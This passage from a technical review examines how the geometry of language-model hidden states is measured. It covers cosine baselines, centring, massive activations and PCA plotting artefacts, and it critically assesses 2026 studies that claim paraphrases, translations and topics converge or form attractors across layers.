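If μ grows from length 10 to length 70 over the layers, the cosine between any two sentences rises from 0.5 to 0.98, but the distance between them stays at about 14. In a plot of unit-length vectors, the cloud would shrink to a fifth of its size, and the sentences would appear to converge regardless of their content.

Real models can come close to this extreme. At the layers where languages mixed most, Holmström and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random pairs of states, depending on the model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tested Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention, on ten sentences about unrelated topics such as cats, pizza and quantum mechanics. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, compared with 0.453 when the researchers averaged the model's token outputs instead.

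A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from random pairs. *TextNCA* (2026), which describes an unusual language model that updates its states in repeated stages, reports both for one prompt. The cosine between "Paris" and "France" rose from 0.48 at the embedding to 0.57 at the end, while the median for arbitrary pairs of tokens rose from 0.22 to 0.43. "Paris" and "France" became more similar, but the difference between their cosine and the median shrank from 0.26 to 0.14.

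Another check is the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside the random-pair cosine. A ratio near 1 means that one shared direction dominates. In the example with μ, the ratio rises from 0.71 to 0.99.

The usual remedy is to centre each layer's vectors before computing cosines. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) does this for every geometric measure in the main part of the study. In the example, the centred cosines are close to 0 at both layers, as they should be, because the sentences haven't moved relative to each other.

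However, centred cosine can show which sentences are close compared with the rest of the set, but not that the whole set is coming together. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if n of them have equal length, their average cosine is always −1/(n − 1), or about −0.05 for 20 sentences. If the whole set shrinks to a tenth of its size around its mean, every centred cosine stays the same. The centred cosine between two sentences also depends on which other sentences the analyst included.

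### A few very large coordinates

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance both add up contributions from all coordinates, so a few very large ones can decide the result. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into these contributions. Coordinate i contributes

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

to the cosine between u and v. They computed the average contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four older models with 768 dimensions each: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied more than 99% of the average cosine.

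The effect of such a coordinate depends on whether it varies between sentences. If it is 100 for every sentence, it pushes all cosines towards 1 but cancels out of every distance, and centring removes it. If it is 100 for some sentences and −100 for others, it also dominates the distances and the first principal component.

Timkey and van Schijndel therefore tested whether the large coordinates also determine which pairs count as similar. They removed the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and compared the new cosines with the old ones across the same pairs. The new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones in the last layer of XLNet and 4.6% in the second-to-last layer of BERT, so almost all the variation in similarity had come from one coordinate out of 768.

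These coordinates dominated the cosine, but they were not the ones that changed the models' predictions most when the researchers set each coordinate to zero in turn. The researchers recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the late layers, where quality had seemed to collapse, did about as well as the others. But standardising also makes an assumption, because it treats every coordinate as equally important.

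Current models have extreme values too, mostly at the start of a text. According to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), these "massive activations" stay roughly constant across inputs, so they add little variance even when they account for most of a vector's length. But they can add a lot of variance when the data mix first tokens with ordinary ones. In an invented example, one token in 30 is a first token of length 1,000, the other 29 have length 50, and all the long vectors point the same way. The direction of the long vectors then holds about 93% of the variance. The first component separates the first tokens from the rest, which land in one tight clump.

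*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations necessarily make a set of states look compressed in this way. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the compression and the extreme length of the first token's state vector appeared together in the middle layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that massive activations emerge within one layer. A plot of token states can therefore seem to collapse from one layer to the next, even if the ordinary tokens have moved no closer together.

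### Distances that grow even for nonsense

Whether prompts move apart or together with depth depends on the measure. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, listed for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, compared measures on several families of prompts. Raw Euclidean distances generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens. The paper attributes this mainly to hidden-state vectors getting longer for all the prompts. Differences in meaning and topic became visible with centred cosine distance.

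The random-token prompts are a useful control. If distances also grow for nonsense, their growth is not evidence that the model is separating meanings. Likewise, an analyst who finds that related sentences converge should check whether random strings do too.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) measured a similar pattern in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, using the last-token states of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in three models. The distances from a state to its nearest and 64th-nearest neighbours both grew from layer to layer. The average cosine hardly changed, staying around 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Two vectors of length r with cosine c are r√(2 − 2c) apart, so when c is constant, distance is proportional to length. The lengths did grow in much the same pattern as the distances.

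Schulte and Rügamer contrast this with earlier work that found cosines rising through the layers of Llama. That work compared tokens within one prompt, which they expect to become more alike because the tokens influence one another. Anyone claiming convergence should therefore also state whether they compared tokens or texts.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, looked at the pairs of prompts that are hardest to tell apart in Llama 3 and Qwen models. Their raw separation tended to grow with depth, but it stayed roughly flat once he divided it by a typical vector length for each layer.

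Convergence also doesn't necessarily mean that a model works well. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) measured the average cosine distance between the hidden states of different contexts, usually at the final layer. Models that predicted text better had hidden states that were farther apart, including those for contexts with similar meanings.

### Can two sentences become the same state?

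Two paths that meet at one point in a plot can suggest that the model has stopped distinguishing the sentences. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability 1, no two different prompts have exactly the same last-token state in the final layer of an ordinary decoder-only transformer. The theorem assumes that training starts from random weights and takes a finite number of gradient steps of normal size.

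The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's operations are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability 1, and gradient steps don't move them into it.

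Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, which they defined as two prompts having hidden states less than one millionth apart. They found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. In another test, they took ten prompts whose states were especially close, tried every possible next token, and again found no collisions. They also recovered 20-token prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, using the states at all positions in one layer.

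Collisions can occur if the software rounds the states coarsely, because rounding is not a smooth operation. Von Strauss found a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers, after rounding the activations to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits, but the states can still take many values when only the weights are rounded.

An injective map can still bring points very close together. Dividing every vector by a million, for example, is injective and makes all the points a million times closer. The theorem is therefore compatible with any amount of convergence by distance, angle or neighbours. When two paths meet in a plot, the theorem rules out only that the two sentences have exactly the same hidden state.

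### Scale, frames and averages

Fitting one PCA to all layers together can make the early layers look like a single point. Suppose two sentences have hidden states at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) in the first layer and at (0, 10) and (0, −10) in the last. The late vectors are much longer, so the first principal component runs along the second coordinate, where both early points have the value 0. Even if the plot shows both components, the early points are only 1 unit apart in a plot that is 20 units tall. The sentences seem to start from a common state and then spread apart, although their first-layer vectors already point in opposite directions.

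The model's final normalisation can bring spread-out hidden states closer together again at the last layer, because shortening the vectors also reduces the distances between them. Schulte and Rügamer leave the last layer out of most of their plots because this step changes it so drastically.

Plotting software usually sets the axis limits to fit the data, so when each layer has its own panel, points can appear to converge when they haven't. Suppose 20 sentences span 10 units at one layer, and at the next layer one of them moves 100 units away while the other 19 stay where they are. The software widens the frame about tenfold, and the 19 sentences appear as a small clump. Automatic limits can also hide real convergence, because a cloud that contracts still fills its frame. Ning and colleagues suggest keeping the axis limits the same across plots for careful comparisons.

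Plots of averages leave out something else. If we write spread for the mean squared distance of a group's members from their own average, then for groups A and B

mean squared distance between members of A and B = (distance between the averages)² + spread of A + spread of B

A plot of one averaged path per group shows the distance between the group averages but not the spread within each group. For example, suppose group A has two sentences whose hidden states lie at 4 and 6 on a line, and group B has two at −4 and −6. The averages are 10 apart, and the mean squared distance between sentences in different groups is 102. At a later layer, A's sentences are at −10 and 10, and B's are at −9 and 9. Both averages are now 0, so the averaged paths meet, even though the mean squared distance between sentences in different groups has risen to 181. The distance between A's two sentences has also grown,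 from 2 to 20.

Averaging over tokens raises the cosine similarity between long texts, which *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves for a simple case. A group of long sentences can therefore look more converged than a group of short ones.

### When the plot hides real convergence

All of these effects can also hide real convergence. Suppose the hidden states of two sentences start at (1, 0, 6) and (−1, 0, −6) and end at (1.5, 0, 0) and (−1.5, 0, 0). Their true distance falls from about 12 to 3. If the analyst fits PCA to the last layer and applies it to the first, the plot shows only the first coordinate, so the states seem to move apart, from a distance of 2 to 3. Growing vector length can also make states seem to move apart while the angle between them shrinks, as in the example with vectors of length 20.

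PCA can also miss convergence that is spread over many directions. In one test, Holmström and colleagues reduced the states with PCA and then measured the share of tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. The share was 3% for both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and the mostly English OPT-6.7B. But XGLM's variance is spread over about 1,700 components, and its languages do mix as neighbours in the full space, where it scored 0.44 on the neighbour measure, against 0.15 for OPT.

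The researchers then trained each model on tasks in English and tested it in other languages. XGLM's average accuracy was 55% and OPT's was 41%, so the difference that the PCA-based score missed accompanied a difference in performance. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation with accuracy in other languages was 0.90 for the neighbour measure and 0.52 for the PCA-based score. The researchers point out that these correlations don't show that mixing causes the better results.

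In other cases, the directions with the most variance hide the pattern. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) found an ordering by meaning in a band of layers, but it became visible only after the researchers removed the strongest principal components. A standard PCA plot shows those components, so an analyst looking for this ordering would have to remove them first.

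## Do sentences with the same meaning converge as they pass through the layers?

Most measurements in the full hidden-state space show that paraphrases and translations are more alike in a model's middle layers than near its input, even after correcting for the similarity between unrelated sentences. Their hidden states can become more alike without meeting at one point. Three studies from 2026 describe attractors that draw related prompts together, but their measurements mainly show that groups of prompts differ from one another.

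### What the three studies compared

Pandey and colleagues ran 150 prompts through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their convergence result rests on 30 of these prompts, ten each for animals, vehicles and emotions. The examples they print are single words, such as "cat", "eagle" and "joy". "Cat" and "eagle" belong to the same category but have different meanings, so the result is about categories rather than paraphrases. Another family of 30 prompts comes closer to paraphrases, with variants such as "the cat" and "a large gray cat". The researchers defined a measure of the cosine similarity between a prompt and its variant at each layer, but they report no values for it.

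*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) compared texts with the same meaning. The original text is a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that sets out the priorities, memory and style of an AI agent. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it by hand and compared all eight versions with seven documents about other agents, such as a legal advisor and a fitness coach. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a replication used Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

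In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) used prompts that share a topic. One set has seven prompts on each of four topics: *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia, Star Wars and Harry Potter. They report that, for instance, questions about Gandalf and questions about Mount Doom end up in nearly the same place at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Pandey and colleagues | Vasilenko | Chytas and Singh |
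|---|---|---|---|
| What the texts share | A category | Their whole content | A topic |
| Pooling | Mean over tokens, or the word's own state | Mean over tokens | Not specified |
| Measure | Distance between groups minus distance within groups | Cosine distance within and between groups | Cosine similarity |
| Plot | PCA and UMAP fitted to layer 0 | t-SNE at layers 8, 16 and 24 | t-SNE, mostly at a chosen layer |
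| Main comparison | Random category labels | Documents about other agents | Other topics |

### Closer together, or only farther from the rest?

For each category and layer, Pandey and colleagues calculated a convergence index:

CI = D(between) − D(within)

D(within) is the mean distance between prompts in the category, and D(between) is the mean distance from those prompts to all others. The index is near zero in early layers and peaks late, at 0.41 in GPT-2 (layers 9 to 10 of 12), 0.58 in TinyLlama (layers 17 to 19 of 22) and 0.53 in Qwen2.5 (layers 23 to 24 of 28). Neither a projection nor growing vector length can have produced this rise, because the distances are measured between full vectors scaled to unit length. With random labels, the index never rises above about 0.02 to 0.03.

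An index of 0.41 can arise without any two prompts moving closer together. Suppose that all prompts are 0.9 apart at an early layer, so the index is zero. If the distance within categories stays at 0.9 and the distance between them grows to 1.31, the index rises to 0.41. It also rises to 0.41 if the distance between categories stays at 0.9 and the distance within them falls to 0.49. The researchers report only the difference between the two distances, so their results support the claim that categories became tighter relative to the distance between them, but don't show whether the distances within categories shrank.

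The plot of the animal prompts seems to show the smaller distances, but it includes no other category, so it concerns a different kind of convergence from the one the index measures. The contraction may also come from the plot's layer-0 axes.

Vasilenko reports both distances, so we can calculate their ratio.

| Model | Layer | Within the eight versions | Between versions and controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
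| Llama | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.41 |
| Llama | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.37 |
| Llama | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.32 |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 0.33 |
| Gemma | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 0.36 |

In Llama, the paraphrases become more similar from layer 8 to layer 24, both in absolute terms and relative to the controls. In Gemma, the distance between paraphrases falls by 23%, but their distance to the controls falls by 30%. All the documents become more alike, and the paraphrases are no closer relative to the controls at layer 24 than at layer 8. Vasilenko counts the shrinking distance between paraphrases as progressive convergence in both models, but only in Llama do they converge relative to the controls.

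The ratios also make the group look tighter than Euclidean distance would. Cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between unit vectors, so a ratio of 0.41 becomes about 0.64 in Euclidean distance, and 0.32 becomes about 0.56. By that measure, two versions of the document are a little over half as far apart as a version and a control at every layer measured.

We can't tell how much of this closeness the layers created, because the measurements start at layer 8. Paraphrases share names and technical terms, so the averages of their token embeddings are probably already close at layer 0. Measuring their closeness at layer 0 would provide a baseline for the later layers.

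Chytas and Singh say that prompts on one topic converge if the mean distance between them is much smaller at some layer than at layer 0. However, they give t-SNE plots and charts of cosine similarity instead of these distances. The cosine charts do show grouping in the full space. With 20 questions about each of several fictional authors, questions about one author have visibly higher cosines with each other than with questions about the others, most clearly at layer 24. Raw distances may still have grown, as they did between the Wikipedia passages that Schulte and Rügamer ran through a model of the same size and family.

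For each set of topics, they choose the layer where the distance between the topics' averages most exceeds the spread around them. This gives layer 18 for literature, 19 for programming languages, 24 for the fictional worlds and 27 for natural languages. This choice suits someone who wants to intervene where topics are easiest to distinguish. But a plot of the best of 32 layers shows the groups at their most distinct, and it can't show whether the prompts approached one another steadily through the earlier layers.

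### What the controls rule out

The random labels in Pandey and colleagues' study are a useful control because they rule out the possibility that any ten prompts would produce a high index, regardless of category.

Their layer-shuffling control can't test the convergence index in the same way. When the researchers put the layers in random order, the index no longer rose steadily. But each layer's index uses only vectors from that layer, so shuffling reorders the values without changing them. For example, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 might become 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.1. Any rising curve would lose its shape this way, whatever caused the rise. Shuffling does test path length and curvature, which depend on which layers are next to each other.

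According to the abstract, all four main effects "vanish" under the shuffled-layer and random-embedding controls, but according to the conclusion, they "survive" them. Perhaps both mean that the controls came out as expected. However, the paper reports no convergence index for the network with random weights, only curvature and the similarity between neighbouring layers.

Pandey and colleagues also treat agreement between PCA, UMAP and t-SNE as evidence that the structure isn't an artefact of projection. Their UMAP plots start from the output of PCA, so they lack whatever PCA left out. Even independent methods can agree on a misleading picture, for example if they all separate two groups that hardly differ in distance. The researchers add that their three phases of layerwise similarity also pass this control, but they calculated those similarities from the full vectors, so the choice of projection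 couldn't affect them.

It is also unclear whether some of the numbers in the same paper are real measurements. The researchers report that an ambiguous word such as "bank" produces increasingly different states in two contexts, with the distance in GPT-2 growing from 0.11 to 0.67. The figure's caption gives almost the same values, 0.103 and 0.666, but attributes the resulting ratio of 6.5 to "mock data". The paper doesn't explain this term, which usually means made-up numbers for testing software. The text gives a ratio of 5.6 for GPT-2, although 0.67 divided by 0.11 is about 6.1.

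The ratios of 4.9 for TinyLlama and 5.1 for Qwen2.5 are also puzzling if they refer to the ambiguous word itself. These models apply position information inside attention, so "bank" has the same embedding in both sentences. The distance at layer 0 is therefore zero, which makes a finite ratio impossible. The ratios could instead be averages over whole sentences, which already differ at layer 0 because the other words differ. Until someone recomputes the ratios with the published code, they are poor evidence that the meanings separate. The caption is a reason to recompute the convergence figures too, although it doesn't show that they are also mock data.

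Vasilenko's controls are stronger. The versions might cluster because they share a format, including blocks of commands in the JSON data format. But giving the control documents the original's command blocks changed their mean distance from the eight versions by only 0.0009 in Llama and 0.0004 in Gemma. Vasilenko then wrote three more controls with the same 11 sections, headings and commands as the original, but about an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach. In Llama, their distances from the versions were 0.0223, 0.0258 and 0.0182 at the three layers, still at least about twice the distances within the group. Shared structure alone therefore doesn't explain the clustering.

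Structure may explain more of the main effect in Llama than the 15% or so that Vasilenko estimates, though. If we take the effect to be the gap between the two distances in the table, matching the structure closes 24% of the gap at layer 8, 34% at layer 16 and 26% at layer 24. In Gemma, the share falls from 26% to 16% and then to 2%, which fits the idea that structure matters less in its later layers.

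To test whether the clustering was specific to the original document, Vasilenko also paraphrased the document for another agent, a financial analyst named Sigma. Those versions clustered too. In Llama, the ratio of within-group to between-group distance was 0.37, 0.37 and 0.29, close to the original's. In Gemma, it rose with depth from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.48, so Sigma's versions became relatively less tightly clustered. Vasilenko concludes that clustering of paraphrases is a general property of language models.

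The original's versions were still closer together in absolute terms than Sigma's, which Vasilenko attributes to the original's richer content. Length is another possible reason, because averages over more tokens tend to lie closer together. Vasilenko reports 609 words for the original and 146 for Sigma, but elsewhere says that all control documents are within 15% of the original's token count.

### Why 28 pairs are not 28 observations

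Vasilenko's main test compares the distances between the eight versions, which form 28 pairs, with the distances in the 56 pairs of a version and a control. The test gives p-values below 10⁻²⁷, but it assumes that all the distances are independent. Each version belongs to seven of the 28 pairs, so if one paraphrase had an unusual style, seven distances would increase together, and the test would treat them as seven separate pieces of evidence.

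Eight of the 15 documents can be chosen in only 6,435 ways, so a test that reassigns whole documents to groups can't give a p-value below about 0.00016. This limit doesn't cast doubt on the clustering, because at layers 8 and 24 in Llama, any two versions were closer to each other than any version was to any control. But the eight versions all come from one text, so the p-value doesn't measure how well the result carries over to other texts. The Sigma test provides more information about this, though it adds only one text.

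### How the result depends on pooling

When Vasilenko used the last token's state instead of the average, the clustering disappeared. At layer 8 in Llama, the mean distance was 0.234 within the group and 0.238 between the groups, and the difference was not significant at layers 16 and 24 either. Vasilenko's explanation is that the last token's state reflects what should come next, while information about the document as a whole is spread across all positions. Averaging gathers this information into one vector.

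To check whether the ends of the documents had masked a last-token signal, Vasilenko cut all the documents to 512 or 256 tokens. The average states still clustered, but the last-token states still did not. This is a weak check on the last-token result, because cutting at a fixed length makes each document stop at an arbitrary word, often in the middle of a sentence. That probably explains why the last-token distances more than tripled, to about 0.76, both within and between groups. The study shows that the documents' average states are similar, but not whether the model is in a similar state when it begins its reply.

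One of Vasilenko's exploratory tests gives better evidence of relative convergence than the main comparison. Vasilenko wrote an 88-word summary of the original document and measured its distance from the average of the eight versions, then did the same for 30 random excerpts of about the same length from the document. In Llama, the summary's distance was 43% of the excerpts' mean distance at layer 8, 26% at layer 16 and 19% at layer 24. In Gemma, it was 16% at layer 8 and 13% at layers 16 and 24. Shared vocabulary is an unlikely explanation, because the excerpts contain the document's own words. But the summary may be closer partly because it is a complete text, while the excerpts are fragments. Testing complete summaries of other documents would show how much that matters.

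Pandey and colleagues describe their prompts as 5 to 15 tokens long, but examples such as "cat" are shorter. If they entered single words into GPT-2 without a start marker, many of those words would be the first token of their text and develop the extremely long vectors typical of that position. If these vectors all point in nearly the same direction, scaling them to unit length would make them almost identical in the middle layers, so an index of about 0.4 at layer 9 would be surprising. The published prompt file and code could show what the researchers pooled.

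Chytas and Singh don't specify how they pooled the token states, although their definition of convergence depends on it. Their questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom both end in a question mark, so the last-token states would start out identical and could only move apart, while the averages over all tokens could converge.

### What the interventions show

Chytas and Singh also tested whether they could control a model using a group's average hidden state, which they treat as its attractor. Several of these interventions worked well without additional training.

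In one test, a model that had learned facts about 200 fictional authors had to stop answering questions about some of them. The researchers compared the model's state with the stored averages for those authors and blocked the answer if the cosine similarity was above a threshold. Overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 97.67 to 0.48 for the smallest set of authors and to 19.54 for the largest. The model's score on other questions hardly changed. ECO, a competing method that requires training, reduced the overlap to 3.32 and 6.94, so it did worse on the smallest set and better on the largest.

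To reduce toxic language, the researchers subtracted the average state of toxic texts at layer 16 of Llama2-7B. The toxicity score fell from 71.60 to 37.66. An existing method that needs paired examples reached 39.54 but kept more of the original wording. In other tests, adding an average state made a model translate code into another programming language and reduced the number of invented objects in image descriptions. Small variations around an average also produced more useful artificial training data than ordinary random sampling. A small Qwen model trained on this data answered 69.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly, against 64.2% with the randomly sampled data.

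These results show that the averages contain information that affects the model's output, but not that the prompts converged, because an average can be useful even when the individual states are widely scattered. For example, if toxic and harmless texts differ by 20 units on average along some direction, subtracting those 20 units can change the output even if each group is spread over 100 units.

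One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that the states don't settle at a single point. The researchers used average states to make the model perform a simple operation, such as subtracting 2, without instructions. For three-digit numbers, an average over examples of different lengths was right 19% of the time. An average over three-digit examples alone was right 43% of the time, despite using fewer examples. If all the examples had reached the same state, both averages would have worked equally well.

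Vasilenko tried a similar intervention, adding the difference between the group averages to Llama's states at layer 24. On five prompts, a score for agent-like behaviour rose from 1.4 to 1.8 out of 5, compared with 2.0 when the model received the full document. Doubling the strength removed the gain, and larger values reduced the score further. This result is suggestive at most, because the test used only five prompts and keyword-based scoring.

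### Paraphrases in the full space

The most detailed recent evidence on paraphrases comes from Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They used DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and roughly 2,000 English sentences of up to ten words, each with a paraphrase. Their measure asks whether two sets of sentences have the same neighbour relations. For each original sentence, they found its nearest neighbour among the originals. They then ranked the paraphrases by distance from the first sentence's paraphrase and noted the rank of the neighbour's. They also did this in the other direction. If r is the average rank and N is the number of sentences,

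similarity = 1 − 2r/N

The score is about 0 for unrelated sets and close to 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. With 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, so many nearest neighbours can differ even when the score is high.

For paraphrases, the score was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly fell only at the last layer. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, showed a similar pattern, although in Gemma the similarity rose earlier and then dipped.

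A high score can reflect shared grammar rather than shared meaning. Acevedo and colleagues also paired sentences with the same grammatical pattern but different meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". When they joined the token vectors end to end instead of averaging them, these pairs scored above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging, which discards word order, lowered the score for shared grammar but raised it for paraphrases. Last-token states showed similar patterns, but with a weaker signal, so the last token is more informative for these short sentences than for Vasilenko's long documents.

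To isolate meaning, the researchers averaged the hidden states of each sentence's translations into six other languages and removed the part of the English states along this average. The similarity between paraphrases dropped sharply, especially in the central layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect. Since the average contains no English, this also suggests that the model represents some of a sentence's meaning along the same directions in several languages.

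In the same study, Acevedo and colleagues tested closeness more directly by comparing each sentence with all the paraphrases using cosine similarity. At the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the three most similar 85% of the time, compared with about 0.15% for guessing. So sentences are close to their own paraphrases relative to the other paraphrases, in addition to having matching neighbours.

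Paraphrases often share words, which could explain some of this closeness. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) tested this by comparing paraphrases of a question with unrelated questions chosen for their similar wording. The paraphrases had a lower average word-overlap score (0.51, versus 0.61 for the unrelated questions) but were still closer in Euclidean distance, so word overlap alone can't explain the result.

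### Translations need a baseline too

Translations are a stricter test because they usually share few words. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared English and Finnish sentences in several models, including one trained without translated text. In PCA plots, the two languages overlap heavily in the middle layers. Cosine similarity between translations rises quickly between layers 4 and 6, stays high, and falls sharply after layer 22.

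However, Finnish sentences paired with random English ones follow the same pattern. The overlap in the plot and the rise in cosines therefore show that the hidden states for the two languages become more alike overall, but not that each sentence moves closer to its own translation.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) separates the two effects by subtracting the average cosine similarity of unrelated sentence pairs from that of translation pairs. The difference is most prominent in the middle layers, across several language pairs and models. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) found a similar rise for English and Korean questions after centring the vectors. That study used the hidden state at the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The marker is the same in both languages, so different final words can't have affected the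 comparison.

The last layers are harder to interpret. In *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025), the hidden states for English and Chinese versions of reasoning problems reach high cosine similarity in the final layers, and so do those for Chinese sentences with reversed word order. The comparison includes only cases where the model answered both versions correctly. If the correct answers are the same, similar late states may reflect the shared answer more than the shared meaning of the questions.

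Shared punctuation can also make the hidden states of different sentences similar. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025), which studied translations in DeepSeek-V3, left out the last two tokens of every sentence because they were always punctuation marks.

### The same arrangement in different places

Translations can have matching neighbours without being close to each other. Suppose three English sentences lie at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0), and their translations at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 5). The distances within each language are identical, so a measure of neighbour relations like the one for paraphrases would give a perfect match. But each sentence's vector is at right angles to its translation's, and a plot would show the two languages along two separate lines.

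*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) gives a real example with separate models that each learned only one language. Their hidden states can't converge in the ordinary sense because the models don't share a space. Yet after a single rotation of one model's space, the nearest match in the other language was the correct translation 98.1% of the time for English and French at layer 8, and 98.7% for English and Russian at layer 6. Matches were best in the middle layers and much worse without the rotation.

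The difference between arrangement and position may also explain an apparent contradiction in Zhang and colleagues' PCA plots of Mistral-7B. After the model was trained on translated questions, the languages were farther apart in the plots, but the researchers concluded that they were better aligned. They based this on the correlation between languages' positions along a single principal component, which rose for several languages with little training data. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so two languages can move apart while their sentences line up better. But the correlation may not be good evidence that individual sentences line up. The task was to classify product reviews as positive or negative, and a component that only separates these two groups would produce a high correlation between any pair of languages.

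In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of when translations share an arrangement and when they also share directions. They created pairs of artificial languages in which several levels of rules generate each sentence from an abstract root. The two languages share the upper levels, which represent meaning, but differ in their lower levels and words. To predict the next word, an ideal model works up from the words to the abstract levels, then back down to the words of the right language. In small transformers trained on these languages, neighbour relations were most similar between the two languages in the middle layers, as the theory predicts.

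This similarity appeared even when no training sentence mixed the two languages. But without mixed sentences, a classifier trained to read the shared abstract content from one language's states did poorly on the other's. It worked across languages only when the training data contained enough mixed sentences. The amount of data needed was roughly inversely proportional to the share of mixed text.

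The theory also gives a reason why translations don't fully converge in the middle layers. A model needs details of the original wording to choose the next word, and the residual stream carries these details forward alongside the more abstract content. Doshi and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B with English sentences and their Polish or Romanian translations. They subtracted from each layer's states whatever a linear formula could predict from the layer before. At most layers, neighbour relations were more similar across languages in what remained than in the full hidden states.

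## Does a path that settles in the plot mean the model has an attractor?

A settled path from an undisturbed run doesn't establish that the model has an attractor, because states must also return to an attractor after a disturbance. The strict definition also requires a step that can repeat indefinitely, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary transformer, which never repeats a step. It does apply to looped transformers, which run the same layers many times. Measurements in the full space show that hidden states settle for nearly all tokens in several of these models but drift in others.

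### Fixed points, contractions and basins

The textbook definitions assume a single rule F that turns each state into the next:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

A fixed point is a state x* that the rule leaves unchanged, so F(x*) = x*. For F(x) = x/2 + 1, the fixed point is 2. Starting from 10, the rule gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, halving the distance to 2 each time.

This rule is also a contraction, which means that some number c below 1 satisfies

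‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖

for every pair of states. Here c is ½. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and every starting state leads to it (Banach's fixed-point theorem).

Many rules don't contract everywhere. F(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³ has three fixed points, at −1, 0 and 1. From 0.1 the state moves to 0.15, 0.22, 0.33 and eventually to 1, while from −0.1 it moves to −1. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it, so 0.1 and −0.1 are in different basins even though they are close together. A state at exactly 0 stays there, but any small push moves it away for good. Undisturbed runs at 0 and at 1 both stay still, so you have to disturb the state to tell which point is an attractor.

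### What "attractor-like" can mean in an ordinary transformer

*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) defines a standard transformer as a chain of blocks that each have their own parameters, and a looped one as a single function applied repeatedly. Because each layer k of a standard transformer applies its own function Fₖ, layer 21 may change a state that layer 20 leaves unchanged. The path also ends at the last layer, so it has no limit to approach.

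A model can still have a weaker property, in which states move closer together without coming to rest. Suppose three layers apply the rules x/2 + 1, x/2 + 5 and x/2 − 3. A state that starts at 0 moves to 1, 5.5 and −0.25, and one that starts at 8 moves to 5, 7.5 and 0.75. The gap between them shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, but neither state comes to rest. We can reasonably call an ordinary transformer "attractor-like" if its later layers bring a disturbed state back towards the path it would otherwise have followed. This claim is about disturbed and undisturbed runs of the same text, so the grouping of related prompts is not evidence for it.

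Growth in vector length can look like such a recovery. In the residual stream, a disturbance stays in the running sum at full length unless some layer cancels it. Suppose a disturbance of length 10 is at right angles to a state that grows from length 50 to 250. The angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states falls from about 11 degrees to about 2, even though no layer has corrected the disturbance.

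### Moving Llama's states across the PCA plane

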